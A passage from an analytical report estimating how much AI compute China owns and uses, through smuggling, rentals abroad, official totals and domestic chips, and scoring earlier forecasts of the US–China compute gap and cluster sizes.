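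The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. In a rough calculation, if three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the rest reached China, the total is about 190,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that leaves about 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws each input at random thousands of times, gives a median of 530,000.

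Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable but doesn't narrow the range much.

The resale half of the estimate starts from the number of sellers in China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI follows an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, or roughly 120,000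 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 145,000.

For 2025, the estimate widens the range for the number of sellers and raises the upper limit on their volumes between April and July, when the H20 was banned. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one company, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of that. The resale half of the estimate gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

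Epoch AI averages the two halves, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure than the weights would suggest, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging draws from them raises the median. The two halves support each other but are not fully independent, because some of the chips that the Financial Times saw on sale may be the same ones that prosecutors say left Supermicro.

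Two other estimates are lower. The model behind CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. ChinaTalk counted each of these as one H100e and added its own median estimate of 312,000 for 2025, for a total of 452,000. Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because it assumes faster chips. It counts 466,000 chips, less than a quarter more than the 378,000 it attributes to ChinaTalk, but it assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and a B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e.

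News changes these models' estimates a good deal. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) collects much of the evidence that has appeared since April. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, the rough calculation above falls from 610,000 H100e to about 435,000.

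Other reports that Grunewald cites count against the lower estimates. The Bangkok company that reportedly received the Supermicro servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. The Information reported that one intermediary had helped move about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, just over half of Epoch AI's median for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025. Some of these chips may be Megaspeed's, and the shipments may cover a different period from Epoch AI's estimate. On balance, the new reports give little reason to prefer the lower estimates to Epoch AI's.

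### Customs records

Trade statistics are a separate way to track where chips went. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a database of AI chip imports that combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

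This is a count by location, so it should exceed the 5% that Chinese companies own on paper if many chips enter the country unofficially. Customs records can reveal some of these chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has to deceive the exporting country but has less reason to deceive Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China.

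At the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. A sixfold discrepancy in this product on this route is hard to dismiss, although some of the servers may have contained no AI chips and countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

### Official Chinese totals

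The Chinese government publishes figures for "intelligent computing power", which is roughly what this section calls AI compute. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports that a vice-minister of industry and information technology put the June 2025 total at 788 exaFLOPs per second. The report doesn't give the numerical precision used for this figure, which can change the total by a factor of two or more.

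Xinhua, the state news agency, later reported a total of 2,185 exaFLOPs per second at 16-bit precision for the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. That growth implies a total of 789 a year earlier (2,185 divided by 2.77), which matches the earlier figure, so that figure must also be for 16-bit arithmetic.

The source for the end of 2025 is the National Data Administration's annual report on "Digital China", published on 8 June 2026. Xinhua's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026) gives the total as 1.59 million petaFLOPs per second, again at 16 bits. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) adds an industry ministry figure for March 2026, presumably on the same basis. An H100 reaches about 0.99 petaFLOPs per second at this precision, not counting a special mode that skips zeros, so the conversion is simple:

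| Date | Official total (exaFLOPs per second) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |

Officials' figure for the end of 2025 is 8% of a world stock of 20 million H100e, or 1.6 million. That is more than the 1.37 million H100e of chips that China bought legally or made, but less than the 1.82 million total that includes ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips. It isn't clear whether officials count smuggled chips. If they do, their total is about 12% below ChinaTalk's, possibly because some chips had not yet been installed in a data centre.

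The growth in the official series is harder to believe. It implies that China added 0.8 million H100e in the second half of 2025, when Nvidia's official sales had largely stopped. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate of everything Chinese chip designers have ever sold. Over the next six months the official total rose by only 0.6 million. Part of the jump in late 2025 probably came from counting more data centres.

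The government also monitors much less computing capacity than the published total. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reported on 30 December 2025 that a national platform could monitor 857,000 petaFLOPs per second, or 54% of the total for the end of that year. The remaining 46% must come from other reporting. The platform could direct work to only 96,000 petaFLOPs per second of this capacity at the time, and CCPIT put the figure at 110,000 the following June.

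Official figures from before 2025 can't be compared with these. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives 280 exaFLOPs per second for all computing in China at the end of 2024, measured with 32-bit numbers, and the Fujian government (2025) puts the "intelligent" part of that total at 90. An H100's ordinary 32-bit speed is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, and the ratio varies widely between chips. The difference between the 90 and the 788 for six months later is therefore not a real ninefold increase.

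### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates this remote access at about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The central estimate is more than Chinese designers' entire output. Zakaria assigned a range to each known project, drew values from those ranges at random, and scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The most important project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving the American cloud company Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Others include Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, along with data centres in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, for which he relied on tender documents and press reports.

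That multiplier is largely a guess. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him.

Megaspeed, a little-known company that rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to reports that Grunewald cites. If those chips averaged at least one H100e each, Megaspeed's purchases alone equal more than a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100e for all remote access. That estimate is therefore plausible, though not necessarily precise.

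The Megaspeed case also blurs the line between owning and renting. Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, doesn't seem to prevent Chinese laboratories from using these overseas chips for large training runs. The chips in a run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but they can all be in Johor while the engineers are in Beijing. Latency would matter if a company tried to spread one run across many sites. ChinaTalk argues that latency probably rules out large runs on these chips, but a reader objected in the comments that latency between China and a foreign data centre is no obstacle to training. The reader thought that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger problem.

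### From 5% to 14%

With an estimate for each category, the lower and higher shares can be reconciled by adding one category at a time to a world stock of 20 million H100e. The table uses ChinaTalk's medians:

| Category added | H100e | Running total | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 0.46 million | 2.3% |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
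| Other Chinese chips | 204,000 | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Chips rented or used abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

The second row corresponds to Epoch AI's ownership estimate. The fourth row is the compute located in China, which is close to the 10% in Epoch AI's import data, although those data run into 2026. The last row is the compute that Chinese companies use, so it is the one to compare with Dean's forecast that China's share of use would stay at about 13%.

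Replacing ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling with Epoch AI's 660,000 raises the last two shares to 10.1% and 15.3%. The world total already includes smuggled and rented chips, because they are part of Nvidia's sales, and adding the smaller Chinese designers' chips raises it only to 20.2 million. ChinaTalk describes China's share as about an eighth, but 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh.

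Zakaria gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e for the total, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute. The limits are almost exactly the sums of the low ends and of the high ends of his four main categories, so all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either one. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 2.2 million to 4 million, or 11% to 20%. The errors in smuggling and remote access may partly cancel, because a chip missing from a Malaysian data centre could be in China or rented to a Chinese company in another building, but not both.

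By these figures, smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of the compute that Chinese companies use. Grunewald independently estimates the share at "almost half". American export policy and the quality of its enforcement therefore affect much more of China's compute than just the legal imports.

### Counting the work instead of the chips

A day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by Nick Corvino, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Corvino estimated how much AI work China does and how many chips that would take. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and he and Zakaria say they compared numbers only after finishing. However, the agreement depends on a questionable step at the end of Corvino's calculation, so it is weaker confirmation than it seems.

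Corvino begins with inference, where his largest category is companies that build AI models into their own software. He estimates this from American data. OpenAI reported that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion, which adds up to at least 290 trillion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, serving them takes about 41,000 H100e running all year. Corvino adds a rough allowance for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others, then assumes that Chinese companies use 40% as much as American ones, which gives 50,000 H100e.

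He estimates that recommendation systems for video and shopping apps use 30,000 H100e, and that surveillance, military and industrial applications use 45,000, the figure he is least confident in. His total for inference, which also includes chatbots, video generation and other uses, is 237,000 H100e running continuously.

Some of the smaller entries are doubtful. Corvino assigns only about 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users who each use 1,000 tokens a day. Serving those casual users would take nearly 16,000 H100e at the speed he assumes for business customers. He may have assumed smaller models for casual users, and the difference is small compared with the total.

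Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Corvino assumes they run 55% of the time, so 237,000 running chips require 431,000 installed ones.

For training, he starts from the chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50% for suspected underreporting. He then estimates how many runs, failed runs and experiments Chinese laboratories carry out in a year, which together take about 298 million H100e-hours. If training chips work for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each H100e provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. Inference and training together need at least 558,000 H100e.

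The total so far, 558,000, is a fifth of the supply count. Corvino accounts for the difference by assuming that only 20% of China's fleet is operating at any moment, since many chips are in transit, in reserve or not yet online. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million. Assuming 30% instead gives 1.9 million, and assuming 10% gives 5.6 million.

But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, both the spare inference capacity and the training chips that sit unused for eight months of the year. If 20% is the share of the fleet that is operating, the size of the fleet is the number of operating chips divided by 0.2. An average of about 271,000 chips are operating, 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training. That implies a fleet of about 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's estimate.

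Corvino's method can produce 2.8 million, but only if about 10% of China's compute is in use at any moment, the lowest value he considers plausible. That rate would also have to apply to the million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, and few companies would pay for rented chips and leave 90% of them idle. Corvino may have missed a good deal of demand, since Chinese companies disclose little about their use of AI and the military discloses almost nothing. His count fits a Chinese total of 1.4 million H100e better than one of 2.8 million, so only supply-side evidence supports the estimate of 14%.

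## Did the overall compute gap widen as forecast?

By the end of 2025, the United States' lead over China in owned chips was already larger than Dean had forecast for 2027. China's share of the compute in use was about 14%, close to his forecast, but that figure relies on a poorly documented estimate that Chinese companies rent a million H100e abroad. In 2026 the world's stock of compute grew faster than Dean expected, and few of the Nvidia chips that the US government had cleared for sale reached Chinese data centres, so China's share of both owned chips and compute in use probably fell.

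### Scoring the share forecasts

Dean's ownership forecast was too high. He expected four Chinese companies to own 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and 8% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI later estimated that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's count of the same chips comes to 5.8%. To reach the share Dean forecast, the four companies would have to own every smuggled chip and every chip that China's smaller designers had sold.

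Most of Dean's error was in his starting point. By the end of 2024, Nvidia had openly sold China A100s, A800s and H800s equivalent to 216,000 H100e, plus about a million H20s equivalent to 150,000. With the 76,000 H100e that Huawei reportedly made that year, the total is about 440,000, or 5% of the 8.5 million that Dean thought existed worldwide. He thought the four companies alone had about 800,000. He was probably right about the direction of change, since Epoch AI found that the Chinese-owned share was falling, although this estimate is too rough to show it.

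Dean's forecast of the share of compute China uses was more accurate. He expected it to slip from 14% to 13% by 2027, and ChinaTalk's figures give 14.2% for the end of 2025. But two of his errors cancelled out. He overestimated the number of Chinese-owned chips, and he added only 4.5 percentage points for chips that Chinese companies rented or smuggled. In ChinaTalk's figures, rented and smuggled chips add 7.4 points, and chips from smaller Chinese designers add another 1 point.

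The estimate of rented chips is the weakest part of this comparison. If Chinese companies rented only half as much as ChinaTalk estimates, they used 11.6% of the world's compute, and a forecast of 13% or 14% was slightly too high. If they rented nothing, their share was 9.1%.

IDC expected China to have 1,037 exaFLOPs per second at the end of 2025, but the official total was 1,590. By June 2026 the official total had passed the level that IDC's growth path implies for the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis's 2023 forecast was too high. It expected China to have more than a million Nvidia chips of at least A100 class by the end of 2024, but ChinaTalk counts 435,000 legal ones, and CNAS estimates that another 140,000 were smuggled in during 2024. The million H20s in China don't count toward the forecast because each has only about half the A100's arithmetic speed.

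| Forecast | What it counts | Later estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean: 9% in 2024, 8% in 2027 | Owned by four Chinese companies | 5% to 6% for all Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Too high |
| Dean: 14% in 2024, 13% in 2027 | Used | 14%, or 12% with half the rentals, end of 2025 | About right so far |
| AI Futures Project: steady 15% to 2027 | Not stated, probably used | The same 12% to 14% | Slightly high |
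| IDC: 1,037 exaFLOPs per second in 2025 | Located | 1,590 (official) | Too low |
| SemiAnalysis: over 1 million chips by end of 2024 | Nvidia chips of at least A100 class in China | About 575,000 | Too high |

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies owned at least 12 times as much as all Chinese companies combined (71% divided by 5.8%). Dean forecast that in 2024 all American owners together would have 9.1 times as much compute as his four Chinese companies, and that in 2027 they would have 10.9 times as much.

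Heim's April 2025 figure of "roughly 10 times" fits ownership better than use. His article, as RAND reprinted it, describes the American advantage as "owning far more, and more advanced, AI chips". If ChinaTalk is right that China used 14.2% of global AI compute, the United States could have used at most the other 85.8%, or about 6 times as much.

### A larger world stock than forecast

Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's ownership data imply about 20 million, so his forecast was only about 10% too low. He seems to have underestimated 2026 production by more. He forecast 25 million H100e worldwide, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million.

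Google's chips add several million more. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the chip designer Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. According to the same page, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and total world capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year.

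If the stock of 20 million H100e also grows by a factor of 2.6 during 2026, it will reach 52 million, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million. That growth would require new chips totaling 32 million H100e. Nvidia's 23 million and perhaps 6 million from Google would leave 3 million for Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others, which is plausible.

Faster growth elsewhere makes it harder for China to keep a constant share. Chinese companies would have needed 5.2 million H100e at the end of 2026 to use 13% of Dean's 40 million, but they need 6.8 million to use 13% of 52 million. That is 3.9 million more than they had a year earlier.

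### How many H200s did China get?

Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, not counting rented chips, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal imports of the H200 to make up about 60% of the total and Huawei's domestically made Ascend chips about 25%. He expected the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories had made illegally for Chinese proxies.

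At 8-bit precision, a B300 equals roughly 2.5 H100e, so the forecast is about 800,000 H100e, with a range from 375,000 to 1.5 million. (Measured by TPP, which counts the B300's 4-bit speed, these numbers would be about 50% higher.) An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 60% of the total is about 480,000 H200s.

Far fewer H200 chips arrived. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 after the US official in charge of export controls described shipments as minimal in mid-July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November, "several" large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and small numbers had come in through intermediaries, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). These reports suggest that some tens of thousands of the chips had reached the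 mainland.

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the family that includes the H200) to China in the quarter to 25 October. She also said that it was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At a guessed price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, that sum would buy 60,000 to 96,000 H200s. Some of those chips may be outside the mainland, where, according to James, buyers had to keep most of their allowance.

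Licensed sales to China made up 2.2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the same quarter.

The main obstacle was the Chinese government. The United States had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies by May, but in July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could get permission to import only limited numbers of chips, for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

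AsiaOne's November report also said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, six times what Nvidia sold to China under licence in the quarter, and exports before that quarter were minimal. Nvidia may not have recorded all the sales yet, intermediaries may have bought chips elsewhere, or the report's two unnamed sources may have been wrong.

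Prices in mainland China suggest that few chips were arriving by any route. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

Chinese companies have also tried to buy weaker chips that need no special US approval. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, but Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). If each card provides about as much compute as an H20, the filled orders would add only 23,000 to 45,000 H100e.

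Grunewald was therefore wrong about the largest item in his forecast, but his total may turn out too low. He expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei to 200,000 H100e, about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000. Including the H200s, China would acquire about 1.5 million H100e, the very top of Grunewald's range, if smuggling continues at ChinaTalk's estimated 2025 rate of about 310,000 H100e and China's smaller designers sell another 200,000.

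### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Huawei's production has also exceeded the main case in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a forecast from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire made the forecast after the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 exports. He estimated how much computing power Huawei would produce relative to Nvidia by multiplying each company's expected number of chips by their rated speeds, using the companies' own product plans.

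His median case for Huawei has 400,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, a million chips in 2026 (half of them 910Cs, half Ascend 950s) and 2 million 950s in 2027. His other case, which he called very aggressive, doubles those numbers. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and 50% more in each of the next two years.

| Year | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, median case | High case |
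|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Under 3% | 5% |
| 2026 | Not given separately | 4% |
| 2027 | 1% | 2% |

McGuire's high case of 800,000 910Cs, or about 614,000 H100e, looks closer to what happened in 2025 than his median case, which was half that. ChinaTalk puts Huawei's total sales through the end of 2025 at 701,000 H100e. Subtracting the 200,000 chips that Huawei reportedly made in 2024, or about 70,000 H100e, leaves about 630,000 for 2025. The split between the two years is uncertain. Some of the chips also contained dies made by TSMC, so the total doesn't show that Chinese factories could produce that many.

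For 2026, Epoch AI forecasts 0.88 million H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. The ratio is 3.8%, almost the same as in McGuire's high case. The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI's figures are about 30% lower than his for both companies. His high case for Huawei is about 1.27 million H100e, and he wrote that 3 million H200s would be about 9% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which implies about 33 million H100e for Nvidia.

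By McGuire's numbers, Huawei can also grow quickly and still lose ground. In the high case, it makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but the 950 is slower than the 910C, so the total computing power of its chips only triples, from about 0.6 million to 2 million H100 equivalents. If new capacity worldwide grew 2.5 times a year, it would increase more than sixfold over the same two years.

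McGuire also argued more broadly that H200 exports would undo much of the American advantage. He estimated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would receive more compute that year than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. This scenario assumed that Beijing would let the chips in. China was refusing to import H20s at the time, which McGuire thought was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But when the US government offered better chips, Beijing restricted those too, so its wish to rely on Chinese chips seems to have been more than a bargaining position.

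### China's share at the end of 2026

The H200s raise China's share at the end of 2026 only modestly, unless far more of them arrive. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had openly bought 1.16 million H100e of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. Huawei's expected 0.88 million brings the total to 2.04 million, or 3.9% of a world stock of 52 million. Adding 100,000 H200s, a generous estimate of Nvidia's sales so far, raises the share to 4.1%. If Beijing releases all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong before the end of the year, the share is 5.1%, still below the 5.8% of a year earlier.

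Estimating how much compute China uses takes more assumptions. The estimate starts with ChinaTalk's figure of 2.84 million H100e for the end of 2025, about a million of them rented. For 2026 it adds 880,000 from Huawei, and the 200,000 from smaller designers and 310,000 from smuggling assumed above. Rentals are harder to guess, so the table shows the result if they stay the same and if they grow 2.6 times, at the same rate as the world's stock.

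| H200s that Chinese companies receive in 2026 | Owned share | Used share, rentals unchanged | Used share, rentals up 2.6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 8.1% | 11.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| 600,000 | 5.1% | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario) | 9.7% | 13.9% | 17.1% |

With 100,000 H200s, rentals would have to more than triple in a year to keep China's share of use at 13%. Rentals have probably grown a good deal. Grunewald expected one cluster that Oracle and ByteDance share in Southeast Asia to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents (roughly 625,000 H100e) in the summer of 2026, though ChinaTalk's total for 2025 already includes part of that cluster.

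Chinese companies may use more compute at the end of 2026 than Dean forecast. He expected 5.2 million H100e, and the calculation gives 6 million if rentals grow 2.6 times and 100,000 H200s arrive. But China's share is lower than he expected because the rest of the world added much more.

### The ratio and the absolute gap

When compute grows this fast everywhere, the absolute gap can grow many times over while the ratio changes little. In Dean's forecast of compute use, American users have 5.8 million H100e and Chinese users 1.2 million at the end of 2024, rising to about 76 million and 13 million at the end of 2027. The difference grows almost fourteenfold, from 4.6 million to 63 million, but the ratio only rises from about 5 to about 6.

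For owned chips, both the difference and the ratio have grown. At the end of 2025, the five big American companies had about 14.2 million H100 equivalents and Chinese companies had 1.16 million, a difference of 13 million. If the five still own 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2026, they will have about 37 million, against 2.1 million in China. The difference would then be 35 million and the ratio about 17 to 1, even though Chinese companies would have nearly doubled their stock.

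Spending suggests that the ratio will keep rising. McGuire reported that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese cloud companies, and that Goldman Sachs expected this to reach nine times as much by 2027. Export controls partly explain the difference, because they prevent Chinese companies from buying some chips. The comparison leaves out some of what Chinese companies pay to use chips abroad, because the cloud company that builds the data centre records the investment.

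Other estimates of the ratio are lower than 17 to 1. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the American share of the world's deployed computing power at more than 70% in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. The writer Dan Wang also estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

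A ratio of 9 to 1 requires China to have at most 10% of the world's compute, because the two countries' shares can't total more than 100%. A ratio of 7 to 1 allows up to 12.5%. If the figures measure use at the end of 2026, Wang's is therefore compatible with either assumption about rentals, while Parrack's would require Chinese companies' rentals to have grown more slowly than the world's stock.

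## Did the gap between the largest US and Chinese clusters widen?

In November 2026, the largest AI data centre in the United States had about nine times as much compute as the largest one that researchers had identified in China. A year earlier, the ratio was probably between five and six. But Chinese companies may be using a site in Malaysia that is about half the size of the largest American one.

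The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, so the size of a country's largest cluster matters as well as its total compute. But the largest cluster doesn't strictly limit the size of a run. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs of the time required. A developer with a much smaller cluster could therefore attempt a run of that size, but would have little computing capacity left for experiments or serving users.

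### What analysts forecast

Pilz and colleagues' data set includes only systems that were on a single campus and at least 1% as fast as the world's fastest at the time. Between 2019 and early 2025, the speed of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5 times a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, which xAI had built in Memphis with 200,000 Nvidia chips. If the trend continued, the largest system would reach 500,000 H100e in June 2026, 1 million in June 2027 and 20 million in June 2030. The 2030 system would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power.

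The United States had about 75% of the 16-bit computing speed in this data set and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. In H100e, which uses the lowest precision each chip supports, American systems totalled 850,000 and Chinese ones 110,000, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so a single large system the researchers missed could change either ratio. They didn't forecast the size of China's largest system, but they expected the United States to stay ahead overall for at least six more years.

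Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) made a bolder forecast. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, and he was arguing for tighter export controls. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that several American companies would have enough chips, and that only well-enforced controls could prevent China from getting them too. A year later, according to Fortune (2026), he still expected clusters large enough to run millions of copies of a powerful AI by about 2027.

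Amodei also compared Colossus with the chips owned by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reportedly 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. He put DeepSeek's total at a third to a half of Colossus and expected the gap "to grow greatly on the next generation of clusters". But this understated the existing gap, because Hopper chips include the much slower H20. Pilz and colleagues thought DeepSeek probably owned 30,000 H20s, equivalent to only 4,500 H100e, and weren't sure that these were all in one place. If the other 20,000 chips were as fast as H100s, DeepSeek had about 24,500 H100e, between an eighth and a quarter of Colossus, which grew from 100,000 to 200,000 chips between September 2024 and February 2025.

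Heim estimated that China would need about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The chips' rated speeds, 2.5 H100e for a B200 and 0.76 for a 910C, give a similar figure of about 330,000. For training, the real number is probably much higher, because large Ascend clusters lose more time to failures and communication delays. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which has about the same 8-bit speed as the B200, does eight to ten times as much training work as a 910C. On that estimate, China would need 800,000 to 1 million 910Cs, more than the 650,000 that ChinaTalk thinks Huawei had sold by the end of 2025.

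The AI Futures Project thought China could partly make up for having less compute by concentrating it. It expected China to start in 2026 and to be nearly finished by 2027. One national project would then have 10% of the world's compute, out of China's 15%. The leading American project would have 15% to 20%, at most twice as much. Dean similarly expected China to devote 90% of its compute to developing advanced AI by the end of 2027, up from between 20% and 40% in 2024.

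### How researchers measured Huawei's Horinger site

The best-documented large site in China is Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an Epoch AI study, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This estimate is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Tennessee.

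The estimate starts with the cooling equipment on the roofs, because satellite images don't show chips. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the servers inside can draw. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because its buildings have few or no cooling towers, and AI servers usually need more than ten times as much power for their floor space as ordinary servers. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment.

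Satellite images help show which buildings are running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades move in the time between the satellite's recordings of different colours. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates their power at 170 MW, allowing for a report that about 76% of the server racks in the area are occupied.

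Cottier and Bye then assume that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gives 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or about 82,000 H100e, which matches their figure apart from rounding. These chip counts imply about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server.

The type of chip is the least certain part of the estimate, since nothing in the images confirms it. But the total is compatible with Huawei's sales, as it would mean Horinger had used about 11% of all the 910Cs available to it by August. An error would also have to be very large to close the 14-to-1 gap, since even the top of the 90% interval is 13% of Colossus 2.

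The gap in power is much smaller than the gap in compute. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is 5.6 times as much as Horinger, so Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt.

Epoch AI expects Horinger's fourth building to raise the site's total to 104,000 H100e in December 2026, and another building, with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, to raise it to 141,000 by early 2028.

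### How the ratio has changed

Horinger is probably not the largest site in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another Inner Mongolian data centre, whose chips may belong to ByteDance, had 123,000 H100e in October 2026. Cottier and Bye think one other site, Huawei's in Wuhu, may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

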